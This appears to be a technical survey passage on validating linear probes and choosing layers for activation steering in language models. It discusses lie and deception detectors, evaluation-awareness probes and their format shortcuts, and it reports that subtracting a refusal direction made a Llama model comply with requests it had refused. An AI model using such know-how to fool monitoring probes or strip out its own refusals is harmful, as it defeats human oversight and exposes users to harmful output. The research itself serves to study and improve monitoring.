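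A monitor has to be tested on new cases to show that it will work on them, even if it has access to more of the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested lie probes in three models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to more layers generally improved detection of lies unlike those in the training data, but it also widened the gap between performance on familiar lies and on new ones. Validation scores therefore became a less reliable guide to performance on new lies.

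### Checks before making a safety claim

A few inexpensive tests would have revealed most of these errors:

1. Negate the statements, or explicitly deny the property. A truth score should follow the truth, and a score for a motive should fall when the text denies that motive.
2. Add an irrelevant sentence and change the format. The score should barely move.
3. Test the probe on new domains, including examples where the concept conflicts with a likely shortcut. Where possible, put positive and negative examples after the same prompt.
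4. Repeat the tests at neighboring layers, and report accuracy at the original cut-off as well as AUROC.
5. Change the activation along the direction and measure whether the model's behavior changes.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) shows why neighboring layers are worth checking. On a test set of denials, one of its deception detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 at layer 40, but only 0.745 at layer 36 and 0.757 at layer 44. These results come from a single run over 16 layers, so a claim based on layer 40 alone would be weakly supported. The peak could still be real, since the study did not test the layers in between. The cut-off also matters. At layer 36, another probe ranked the same set with a score of 0.967 but flagged no lies.

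A probe can make the same mistake at every layer, so agreement between layers doesn't show that it is right. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote user messages as benchmark-style questions. At each of the five layers reported, from layer 8 to layer 31, the probes classified 94% to 95% of the rewritten messages as evaluations.

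Because Devbunova had already matched the lengths of the two kinds of training text, a baseline that classifies prompts by length, like one in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), would not have exposed the problem. Training on both contexts in both formats reduced the error to between 5% and 7%. That result is for held-out examples of the same four kinds, so it does not show how the new probes would handle another format.

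### A rule for admitting layers

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, turned several of these checks into a rule for choosing layers. They asked why Gemma 4 12B attributes kinder motives to a whistleblower than people do. The model might represent malice but leave it out of its answers, or it might represent little malice. They compared the model's ratings of four motives (duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm) with probe scores at the token just before each rating.

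They trained the probes on short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event appeared in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then put the probe's score $s$ on a scale where 0 is the average for texts stating the opposite motive, $\mu_0$, and 1 is the average for texts stating the motive itself, $\mu_1$:

$$I = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}.$$

Wu and Shi tested every third layer from layer 6 onward and admitted a layer for a motive only if it met these conditions:

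| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Separate texts that state the motive from the others, on events not used in training | AUROC of at least 0.8 |
| Add that the whistleblower acted "on a Tuesday afternoon" | $I$ changes by less than 0.2 in every version of the story |
| Add that the whistleblower did not want to harm the colleague (intent to harm only) | $I$ stays below 0.5 in every version |

Layers 27 to 45 passed the rule for self-interest and intent to harm, but only layers 33 to 45 passed it for concern for others. For duty, layers 15 and 18 passed as well as 27 to 45. Wu and Shi averaged the probe scores over all the passing layers, so the result did not depend on picking the best one. They fixed the lists of layers in a pilot run, and every listed layer passed again in the main experiment. In the version of the model without chat training, no layer passed for self-interest or concern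 for others, so the probe scores for those motives were unusable.

The probe scores for intent to harm were low, and so were the model's ratings. When the whistleblower reported the fraud internally, the probe score was 0.10 and the rating, on a similar scale, was −0.02. Wu and Shi concluded that the model represents little malice and does not hide it. They supported this by showing that the probe score rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that the whistleblower wanted to harm the colleague. Any claim of absence needs a positive control like this, because a probe that detects nothing would also give low scores. Wu and Shi caution that a score near zero rules out only a linear signal along the direction they tested.

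Anyone who adopts the rule should adjust its thresholds to the size of the effect. The rule lets an irrelevant sentence change the score by up to 0.2, which is more than the 0.12 gap between the probe score and the rating for intent to harm. For duty and concern for others, the ratings exceeded the probe scores by 0.49 to 0.74 when the whistleblower reported the fraud internally or to the authorities, so those findings are much more reliable. The rule also tests denial for only one of the four motives, and it can accept a layer even when a neighboring layer fails. For duty, it accepted layers 15 and 18 but rejected 21 and 24. A stricter version would require neighboring layers to pass too.

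### Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can pass every test on new text while detecting something that does not affect the model's behavior. To test for this, Wu and Shi added vectors to the activation at the token where the model gives its rating. Adding the mean difference between texts about harm and texts about concern for others gradually changed the ratings for intent to harm. Random vectors of the same length stopped the model from answering with a number.

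Shifting along the direction of the probe's weights gave a different result. The two groups of texts were only 0.07 units apart along that direction, compared with 20.6 along the mean difference. Shifts of up to five times the 0.07 units barely changed the ratings, and much larger ones again stopped the model from answering with a number. If Wu and Shi had tried only the probe's weights, they might have concluded that the model does not use its representation of the motive.

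Shifting the model along the mean difference between harm and concern for others, by no more than that difference, mainly affected its ratings for intent to harm. A separate experiment used the mean difference between texts about harm and texts about duty, which had a less specific effect. Pushing the model along this second vector until its ratings for intent to harm matched people's also raised its ratings for self-interest to nearly the human level, so the vector does not isolate one kind of malice.

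Failing to change a model's behavior by adding a direction at one layer is weaker evidence than succeeding. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the best layer to probe for evaluation awareness was at a median depth of 46% across 35 models. Adding the direction at a single layer had almost no effect on behavior in the three models tested. The model may not use the direction, or a change at one layer may be too small or come at the wrong depth. Ying and colleagues found that their general truth direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while directions for particular types of truth improved it. The general direction could still be useful in a monitor, but its accuracy as a probe is not evidence that the model relies on it to answer truthfully.

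## Why a good layer for probing can be a bad layer for steering

An accurate probe at a layer does not guarantee that steering will work there. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that trained linear probes were more than 93% accurate at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect on the output.

The experiment covered five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. Each prompt had a single correct next token. For each family, Billa chose one target answer, such as "9" for arithmetic, and computed the mean difference between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Adding this vector to the other prompts should make the target more likely. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability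 of the target, "November", by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

The 93% is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper implies that the probes separated prompts with the target answer from the rest. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had that answer, so always answering "no" would be right 98% of the time. A small nonlinear network, trained to adjust the activation before it enters the model's output layer, provides better evidence. For sequences, it recovered the exact answer from the whole vocabulary 91% of the time at layer 5, although such a network can also compute part of the answer itself.

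### The logit lens as a score

The output layer, which the logit lens applies to an intermediate activation, rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row $u_t$ for each token $t$. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the highest score wins. Billa measures how often the winner is already the correct answer:

$$\text{acc}_\ell = \text{share of prompts } i \text{ where } \arg\max_t\; u_t \cdot \text{norm}\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big) = t_i ,$$

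where $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt $i$. Guessing would score almost zero, because the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The score requires no training. A probe can use any direction that happens to separate the examples, but the logit lens can only use directions that the model's own output layer reads.

### Why alignment with the output matters

Suppose that the later layers carry a steering vector forward unchanged, and ignore the rescaling. Adding $\alpha d_\ell$ then changes the logit of token $t$ by $\alpha\, u_t \cdot d_\ell$. Because $d_\ell$ is a difference between two averages,

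$$u_t \cdot d_\ell = u_t \cdot \mu_\ell^{+} - u_t \cdot \mu_\ell^{-} .$$

Steering changes the target token's logit by the difference between two averages: the token's average logit on prompts where it is the right answer, minus its average on the other prompts. Both are computed by applying the output layer directly to activations at the steered layer. Steering therefore raises the target's logit only if the first average is already higher than the second at that layer.

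The target also has to beat its rivals. Its odds against another token $s$ are multiplied by

$$\exp\big(\alpha\,(u_t - u_s)\cdot d_\ell\big).$$

An exponent of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which raises a token's probability against a single alternative from 10% to 45%. If the exponent is 0, the odds stay the same, even when a probe along $d_\ell$ is perfect.

Billa tested this on pairs of concepts with two possible answers. For Europe and Asia, the target ranked third in the vocabulary when Billa passed the steering vector through the output layer, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.198. For even and odd numbers, the target ranked below 13,000th, and steering raised its probability by only 0.006. The logit lens was right on 27% of the even-or-odd prompts at its best layer, so moderate accuracy does not guarantee that the steering vector favors the target.

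The derivation leaves out how later layers respond to the vector. For a small push, the full change in the logit is $u_t \cdot J d_\ell$, where $J$ combines the Jacobians of all the later layers and the final rescaling. This change, like the gain that Nettasinghe and Joseph predicted, can be large even if $u_t \cdot d_\ell$ is zero, because later layers may turn the push toward the target. Alignment with the output is therefore only one way for steering to succeed.

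### Arithmetic from layer 18 to layer 25

The arithmetic prompts show that an answer can be present several layers before the output layer can decode it. The last column of the table gives Billa's measure of sensitivity, the change in the output logits per unit length of a small random perturbation.

| Layer | Logit lens accuracy | Accuracy of the nonlinear network | Sensitivity to a random push |
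|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 1,038 |
| 19 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 958 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 | 880 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 807 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 699 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 583 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 | 415 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 | 1,469 |

Between layers 18 and 23, the nonlinear network's accuracy barely changes, while the logit lens's accuracy rises from 0% to 69%. Steering worked best at layer 23, where it raised the probability of "9" by 0.130, and almost as well at layer 24, where it raised it by 0.120. In another comparison, steering raised the probability by 0.239 at layer 23 but by only 0.006 at layer 13, in the middle of the model. The effect at layer 23 differs between the two comparisons, so the ranking of layers is more reliable than the exact effect sizes.

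The last column shows that a random push at layer 18 changes the output 2.5 times as much, per unit of length, as one at layer 24. Part of the difference is probably due to activations growing with depth, which makes a push of fixed length relatively smaller. Still, the output does respond to changes at earlier layers, so the early mean difference seems to fail because it does not move the output toward the target.

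### How well the score picks a layer

In four of the five families, the layer with the highest logit lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best steering effect. In the fifth, geography, it gave 0.1%. The table shows the increase in the target's probability at the layer each rule chose. The paper omits the probe's result for two families because those families had fewer than ten target prompts.

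| Family | Best of all layers | Highest logit lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | below 0.001 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The score failed for geography because it peaked at 0.28 in the last layer, layer 25, while steering worked best at layer 22, where the score was 0.26. With the last layer excluded, layer 22 has the highest score, so choosing by score gives the full steering effect. Billa considers the last layer anomalous in several models, so excluding it is reasonable, but this rule needs testing on new concepts.

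Always choosing the second-to-last layer would have done nearly as well as the score, with at least 92% of the best effect in four families and 79% in geography. The trained probe was a poor guide, though not always a disastrous one. It was so accurate everywhere that its best layer was close to arbitrary. (The tuned lens found the best layer only for geography.)

Steering effects and logit lens accuracy both rise with depth, so a correlation between them could reflect depth alone. Across the 130 combinations of family and layer, their rank correlation was 0.78. After controlling for layer number, the correlation was 0.51, which corresponds to about a quarter of the remaining variance. For geography alone, it was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

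Even 0.51 may overstate the role of alignment. The control removes only a straight-line trend, but logit lens accuracy stays at zero for most of the network and then rises sharply, so any other property that appears late would still correlate with it. Neighboring layers are also similar, so the 130 combinations provide much less evidence than 130 independent tests.

The score can also help predict whether a concept can be steered at all. In five models, the correlation between a concept's highest score and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Many of these concepts had both a score and an effect near zero, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

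All of these tests required a single correct next token, but a deceptive or sycophantic reply can begin in many ways. Billa suggests scoring the first token of a longer answer, or all the tokens that fit a concept, but has not tested either idea systematically. Selectors built on contrast pairs do not need a single correct token.

### Behaviors that respond to earlier steering

Refusal can be steered from a middle layer, which may seem to contradict the arithmetic results. In a 16-layer Llama model, Billa computed the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting it at layer 13 made the model comply with requests it had refused. Steering was also effective at layer 8, halfway through the model, but subtracting the difference at layer 0 changed nothing.

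These results are compatible because a refusal is a kind of response, not a particular token. The refusal vector can work by making later layers represent a request as harmful or harmless. Those layers then produce suitable words, so the vector doesn't need to favor any of them when it is added to the stream. But the vector for "9" has to promote one answer that the prompt gives no reason to produce.

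Billa attributes the success at the middle layer to how well the refusal direction separated the two kinds of request there, with 98.8% accuracy. But for facts, good separation did not predict successful steering. The refusal experiment also used separation instead of logit lens accuracy to choose the layer, so it does not test the argument about output alignment. Separation and steering had a correlation of 0.945 over the eight layers tested, but both increased with depth.

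*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that even factual tasks can respond best to early steering. It used function vectors, which represent a task rather than an answer. Each is the mean difference in activations between prompts with worked examples of a task and prompts without them. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for naming capitals at layer 4 produced the right capital in 88% of cases, but the logit lens had the expected token in its top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

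The same vector produced different capitals for different countries, so it could not have promoted one fixed answer. Nadaf concludes that it acts as an instruction that the remaining layers carry out. In the same model, Billa's logit lens accuracy for geography peaked at layer 25. A vector for the task of naming capitals can therefore work at a much earlier layer than a vector for a particular answer.

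The 88% and 5.6% are not directly comparable. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but checked the logit lens only for one expected next token. Even during steering, that token was in the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases. This suggests that the answers often began with a different token, so the gap is probably exaggerated. The finding that early layers were best for steering does not depend on this comparison.

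Asking clarifying questions, which Jalal-Kamali influenced by steering halfway through the network, is another behavior with many possible wordings. The evidence so far supports starting the search for a steering layer in the last quarter of the network to promote a particular word, and in earlier or middle layers to change a task or a general behavior.

### Comparing layers at the same dose

A steering vector can also seem to fail at a layer because it is too short there. Billa added each mean difference without rescaling it, so steering was weaker at layers where the class means were closer together. This may partly explain why steering failed at early layers.

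Normalizing every vector to length 1 and using the same $\alpha$ does not solve the problem, because the activations themselves vary in length. A common correction is to make the push the same fraction of the activation at every layer. If $n_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha_{\text{ref}}$ is the strength at a reference layer, then

$$\alpha_\ell = \alpha_{\text{ref}}\,\frac{n_\ell}{n_{\text{ref}}} .$$

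Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a study of how traits pass from one model to another through training data. They trained copies of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, and took the average difference between the copies' activations and the original's. They added that direction to the original model as it answered questions about choosing an animal, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. A push of length 300 was 93% as long as the activations at layer 26. Without the correction, the same push would have been about 141% as long as the activations at layer 24 but only 73% as long at layer 27.

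The table shows results from an early test at four layers, all with the same relative dose of a little over 90%. The second column shows how far the activations of models with the trait had moved along the direction.

| Layer | Shift along the direction, relative to activation length | Answers mentioning owls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 | 1 of 300 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 4 of 300 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 6 of 300 |
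| 24 | 0.42 | 225 of 300 |

The doses were already scaled for activation length, so length doesn't explain the jump from 6 to 225. The probe's signal doesn't explain it either, because the relative shift was the same at layers 16 and 24. The probe detected the trait on every prompt at all 28 layers, but the effect of steering varied widely by layer. In a full sweep at a similar dose, steering at any of layers 1 to 20 produced owl mentions in at most 2% of answers. The rate rose from 12% at layer 21 to 98% at layer 26, then fell to 8% at layer 28.

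The push at layer 16 still shortened the model's answers, to 86% of their normal length compared with 81% at layer 26, but it did not make the model mention owls. That fits the output-alignment explanation, since success depended on a particular word, but Vo and colleagues did not test this with the logit lens. They also point out that earlier work had steered the same model at layers 16 and 20 for other traits, so the late range is not a fixed property of the model.

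Steering strength can reasonably be measured relative to either the length of the activations or the distance between the class averages. Suppose the activations have length 100 at an early layer and 400 at a late one, and the class averages are 5 and 80 apart. Steering at 20% of activation length then adds a vector of length 20 at the early layer, which is four times the distance between the averages, and a vector of length 80 at the late layer, which equals that distance. A comparison of layers should therefore report steering strength in both units.

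Steering can require a much larger change in activations than the one that occurs naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested function vectors on prompts whose worked examples had mismatched answers. They also measured how much the last token's activation changed when the examples had correct answers instead. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors scaled to the length of this change had little effect.

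A fair comparison between layers tests several relative doses at each layer and records damage to the text as well as the desired effect. Otherwise, a layer may look best only because it tolerates the chosen dose. Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. In the owl experiment, random vectors produced the word in at most 3.7% of answers.

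### How a push fades

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate how happy or sad each one was. They steered the model by adding a linear probe's weight vector at a layer where their probes were close to their most accurate. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers, and the model's ratings did not change. When they steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output.

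The type of vector also mattered. Mean-difference vectors changed the ratings even when added at a single layer, so the effect of single-layer steering does not always fade. Wu and Shi saw a similar contrast with motives. One possible reason is that later layers do not respond to the part of a probe's weights that only cancels noise.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to later layers correcting the change, but rotation of the concept's direction between layers could produce the same measurements. The residual stream carries an added vector forward unless a layer removes it, while each later probe measures along its own direction. If the directions at two layers have a cosine of 0.5, the later probe measures only half the length of an added vector that is still fully present. The vector also becomes a smaller share of the activation as activations grow. A vector of length 10 falls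 from 20% to 10% of the activation's length when that length grows from 50 to 100.

A researcher can separate these explanations by running the model on the same text with and without steering, then subtracting the activations at each later layer. If the difference still contains the original vector at full length, the later layers have not removed it, and the fading comes from rotation or dilution. If that component shrinks, the later layers have written something that cancels it. Steering at several layers can help in either case, because it adds the vector again and can follow the concept's direction as it changes. It also increases the total amount of steering unless the researcher divides the original strength between the layers.

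The context can also counteract an edit made at a single layer. In prompts with mismatched examples, Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's activation at one early layer with the activation from a prompt with correct examples. This gave less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at that layer and every later one. A likely reason is that the later layers still attend to the mismatched examples, which brings back their influence.

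A small edit at one layer can be enough when later layers depend on the edited information. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down the current state of a puzzle after each move. At layer 12, they changed the activation of the written state by about as much as activations naturally differ between two states, without changing the text. The model then computed the next state from the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits.

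Models can also correct the effects of steering in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started over and gave a better answer while the steering continued. The researchers took their vectors from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 of 80, but steered at layer 33 because the results were clearer there. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process its effects and possibly correct them.

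This remains a hypothesis because the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results and did not systematically compare depths. Using layer 50's vectors at layer 33 may also have changed what they represented. Restarts can also happen without any correction between layers. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched comparison with steering, so reading its own off-topic words was enough to trigger a restart. Testing the hypothesis would require steering at several depths with each layer's own vectors, using doses that push the first part of the response equally far off topic at each depth.

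## Scores that choose a steering layer without trying every layer

The most direct way to choose a steering layer is to steer at each one on held-out examples and measure the results. Several recent methods are meant to avoid these trials by scoring layers from their activations alone. Their results are mixed, and the trials often take little compute when the researcher needs only one layer.

### Steering at every layer

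In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) used such trials to choose a layer for each of 13 behaviors. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which matched the behavior. At each layer, they added the steering vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to this difference against strength. The slope of the line is the steerability, which is positive if more steering produces more of the behavior. For each behavior, they chose the layer with the highest average slope.

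For a model with 32 layers, 200 held-out questions and six nonzero strengths, trying every layer takes 38,400 runs, plus 200 without steering. Each run only requires processing a question and comparing two possible next tokens. Open-ended behaviors take far more work, because the model has to write a full reply each time and a person or another model has to judge it. The number of runs also rises steeply when several layers are steered together, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes trials as straightforward for one layer but impractical for sets of layers.

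The trials should also measure damage to the model's other outputs. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) had the steered model explain its answer in 200 tokens and computed the text's perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns the text a lower probability. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) measured both perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test. A steered model can still write fluently and pass a knowledge test while refusing harmless requests, so a safety application needs its own tests of unrelated behavior.

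Measuring both the intended effect and the damage to the model's output can change the choice of layer. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, steering Qwen2.5-3B toward self-awareness at layer 25 raised the probability of the matching answer from 57% to 65% but nearly doubled perplexity, from 4.6 to 8.6. Steering at layer 35 raised the probability to 67%, with a perplexity of 5.7. A sensible approach is to set a limit on damage in advance, pick the layer and strength with the largest effect within it, and measure that effect again on new examples, since the best score in a search is likely to be too high.

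### LayerNavigator

Sun and colleagues score each layer using the activations that a researcher has already computed to build the steering vector. Let $v$ be the steering vector at one layer, and let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two members of contrast pair $i$. The score is the sum of two terms:

$$D = \frac{v^\top S_b\, v}{v^\top (S_b + S_w)\, v}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_i, v), \qquad \text{score} = D + C .$$

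The matrices $S_b$ and $S_w$ describe how much the activations vary between the two classes and within them, after each entry has the same overall spread. $D$ is therefore the share of the variation along $v$ that separates the classes. If the class averages are $k$ standard deviations apart along $v$, then

$$D = \frac{k^2}{k^2 + 4},$$

which gives 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 0.9 for $k = 6$. $C$ measures agreement between the pairs. It is 1 if every pair differs in exactly the direction of $v$, and close to 0 if the pairs have little direction in common.

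Both terms describe the activations at the layer itself, so, like probe accuracy, neither measures how later layers respond to the vector.

*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compares LayerNavigator's choice with the best layer found by steering at every layer. For mean-difference vectors, tested on three models and three traits, the choice was within two layers of the best in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it was 23 layers away, but the model already gave the matching answer with a probability of 0.94 without steering, so no layer could have helped much. The score was less reliable for some other kinds of vectors. For vectors built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, the choice in Qwen3-14B was 7 to 16 layers from the best.

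They then altered the prompts with synonyms, misspellings and similar edits that an algorithm selected to make steering fail. In Qwen3-14B, the distance between LayerNavigator's choice and the best layer for mean-difference vectors grew from 1–2 layers to 9–17. LayerNavigator's choice moved by no more than 5 layers on average, so the best layer must have moved by at least 7. Full trials on the original prompts would therefore also have picked a layer far from the new best one. Ordinary users' wording should cause less trouble than these edits, but held-out prompts should still be as varied as the ones the model will receive.

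### TopoSteer and the spread of the differences

TopoSteer (Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) treats each pair's difference $\delta_i$ as a point. It connects all the points with the shortest possible tree of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and uses the tree's total length as the layer's score. It then chooses the layer with the longest tree. Like LayerNavigator, it needs only the contrast pairs.

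The table shows the differences for three hypothetical contrast pairs at two layers of a model. To compute $D$, we assume that all the negative examples are at the origin. Both methods first rescale the entries, but we omit that step here.

| Differences | Mean | Agreement $C$ | Separation $D$ | Tree length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0),\ (2,0),\ (3,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| $(1.9,0),\ (2,0),\ (2.1,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 1 | 0.997 | 0.2 |

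The steering vector is the same at both layers, and every pair is consistent with its direction. The classes are less spread out at the second layer, so LayerNavigator ranks that layer higher and TopoSteer ranks it lower. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the class averages stay fixed and all the variation within the classes grows by the same factor, the tree gets longer and $D$ gets smaller.

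They argue that because the steering vector is an average of the individual differences, a score should examine those differences directly, including their spread, or how far apart they are. $C$ ignores spread because it uses only angles. The two members of a pair contain the same question followed by "Yes" or "No", so at the first layer the differences reflect little more than that one word and form two tight clusters in their plots. The clusters widen in later layers, by which point the model may have related the answer to the question. This suggests that a layer with almost no spread may not yet represent the behavior at all.

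This explains why very little spread is a bad sign, but it doesn't explain why more spread would always be better. The proof shows that the two scores can disagree but doesn't show which one predicts successful steering. Spread can also be noise, which makes the average less representative of the individual pairs. According to the paper, mean-difference steering assumes that one vector represents every pair, and the tight cluster in the table's second row meets that assumption better than the first row does.

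The rescaling makes this problem worse. If the classes are $k$ standard deviations apart in every entry, rescaling divides the tree length by $\sqrt{1 + k^2/4}$. At $k = 2$, this lowers the score by 29%. A layer where the classes do not differ keeps its full score, even though its mean difference is only noise. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version without this penalty but leave testing it to future work.

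TopoSteer acknowledges that spread can be harmful when the pairs form two distant clusters, because the average can fall in the empty space between them and represent neither. To detect this, it also reports what share of the tree's total length comes from the longest line. But with 700 pairs, a line ten times as long as each of the others would make up only 1.4% of the total, so a low share does not rule out two clusters.

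Nguyen and colleagues also test a variant that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. Both rows of the table would then score 0 because all the points coincide. This variant ignores variation in length, which was the main argument for the method. It also gives high scores to layers where the pairs disagree in direction, while LayerNavigator's $C$ gives those layers low scores.

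### Results for five models and six traits

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six traits, including conscientiousness and self-improvement. For each trait, they built the vectors from about 700 pairs and tested them on 100 other questions. They steered at the one, two or three highest-scoring layers, always at a strength of 1. The baseline used layers picked at random from the middle third of the network. The table shows results for steering all the chosen layers at once. Each value is the probability of the answer that matched the trait, averaged over the six traits and over steering one, two and three layers.

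| Model | No steering | Random middle layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| Average | 75.3% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 81.5% |

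The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, tied in one and lost in four. That count is for the unit-length variant, and it stays the same if the better variant is used in each combination. The main variant won seven, tied one and lost seven. The main variant was also less than one percentage point from LayerNavigator in nine combinations, so the evidence does not favor it over LayerNavigator.

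The unit-length variant has the highest average only because of Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, it averages 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for the main variant and 82.3% for LayerNavigator. When it had to choose a single layer in Qwen2.5-3B, it chose the last one for all six traits, so always steering there would have worked just as well. If the researchers added the vector after the last block, no later layer could combine it with the content of the question, so the vector could shift the model's general preference for "Yes" or "No", or its confidence, but not make the model apply the trait to a particular question. The gain may therefore not carry over to open-ended replies.

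Random middle layers did nearly as well as the scores in the two larger Qwen models, with every result within 1.2 points of LayerNavigator and the main TopoSteer variant. These models already gave the matching answer more than 80% of the time, which left less room for steering to help. In Llama 3B, LayerNavigator beat random middle layers by an average of 3.7 points.

Steering at a poorly chosen layer can also be worse than not steering. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at two or three layers with the main TopoSteer variant lowered the average probability from 64.3% to about 61%. LayerNavigator fell below the unsteered model in three of the 15 combinations. In the worst case for a single trait, steering at LayerNavigator's three layers lowered conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B from 69% to 52%, while steering at the unit-length variant's three layers raised it to 85%. Every vector had the same strength,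 so some of these failures may come from the wrong strength rather than the wrong layer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested class separation alone, the $D$ term of LayerNavigator, which averaged 77.1%, slightly below the random layers. However, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Predictable Steering* that a separation measure called $d'$ reliably identified the best steering layer for five sets of multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-9B-IT. As usually defined, $d'$ is the distance $k$ used above, so it would rank layers in the same order as $D$ on the same activations. The different results probably come from the models, questions or data preparation, and they make it hard to predict whether separation will work for a new model.

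### Choosing a layer for each prompt

All the methods so far use the same layer for every prompt, but the best layer can vary between prompts. Gadgil and colleagues (April 2026) found that a prompt's best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). Steering each prompt at its own best layer would have raised steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. These are upper limits, because finding each prompt's best layer required trying every layer and knowing the desired answer.

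Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the best layer for a new prompt from the prompt's embedding, a vector that summarizes the text's meaning. Steering at the predicted layers raised the steerability of mean-difference vectors by 19% in the Llama model and 12% in the Qwen model, compared with the best fixed layer. The predicted layers also did better than the fixed layer on average when the researchers added text encouraging or discouraging the behavior to the prompts. In two tests scored by the probability of whole open-ended replies, one for truthfulness and one for safety, the predicted layers did better in seven of eight comparisons.

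Training the network still requires steering at every layer on every training example to produce the labels. This takes about 77,000 runs for 400 examples in a 32-layer model. Gadgil and colleagues argue that training the network needs no more compute than choosing a fixed layer, which also requires a sweep. But a smaller sample may be enough to find a fixed layer, because it only has to work well on average, while the network needs enough examples to learn how the best layer depends on the prompt.

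Nelwan and Wicaksono (August 2026) extended the idea to several layers per prompt. They also steered at each layer separately on labelled training questions, then trained a network to predict the ranking of the layers from the prompt's embedding. The table gives their results for a single layer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which show how much each kind of information helps. Each value is the average probability of the matching answer over six traits.

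| How the layer was chosen | Probability |
|---|---|
| No steering | 77.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 81.2% |
| Best fixed layer in steering trials | 85.3% |
| Predicted for each prompt | 87.0% |
| Best layer for each prompt | 87.5% |

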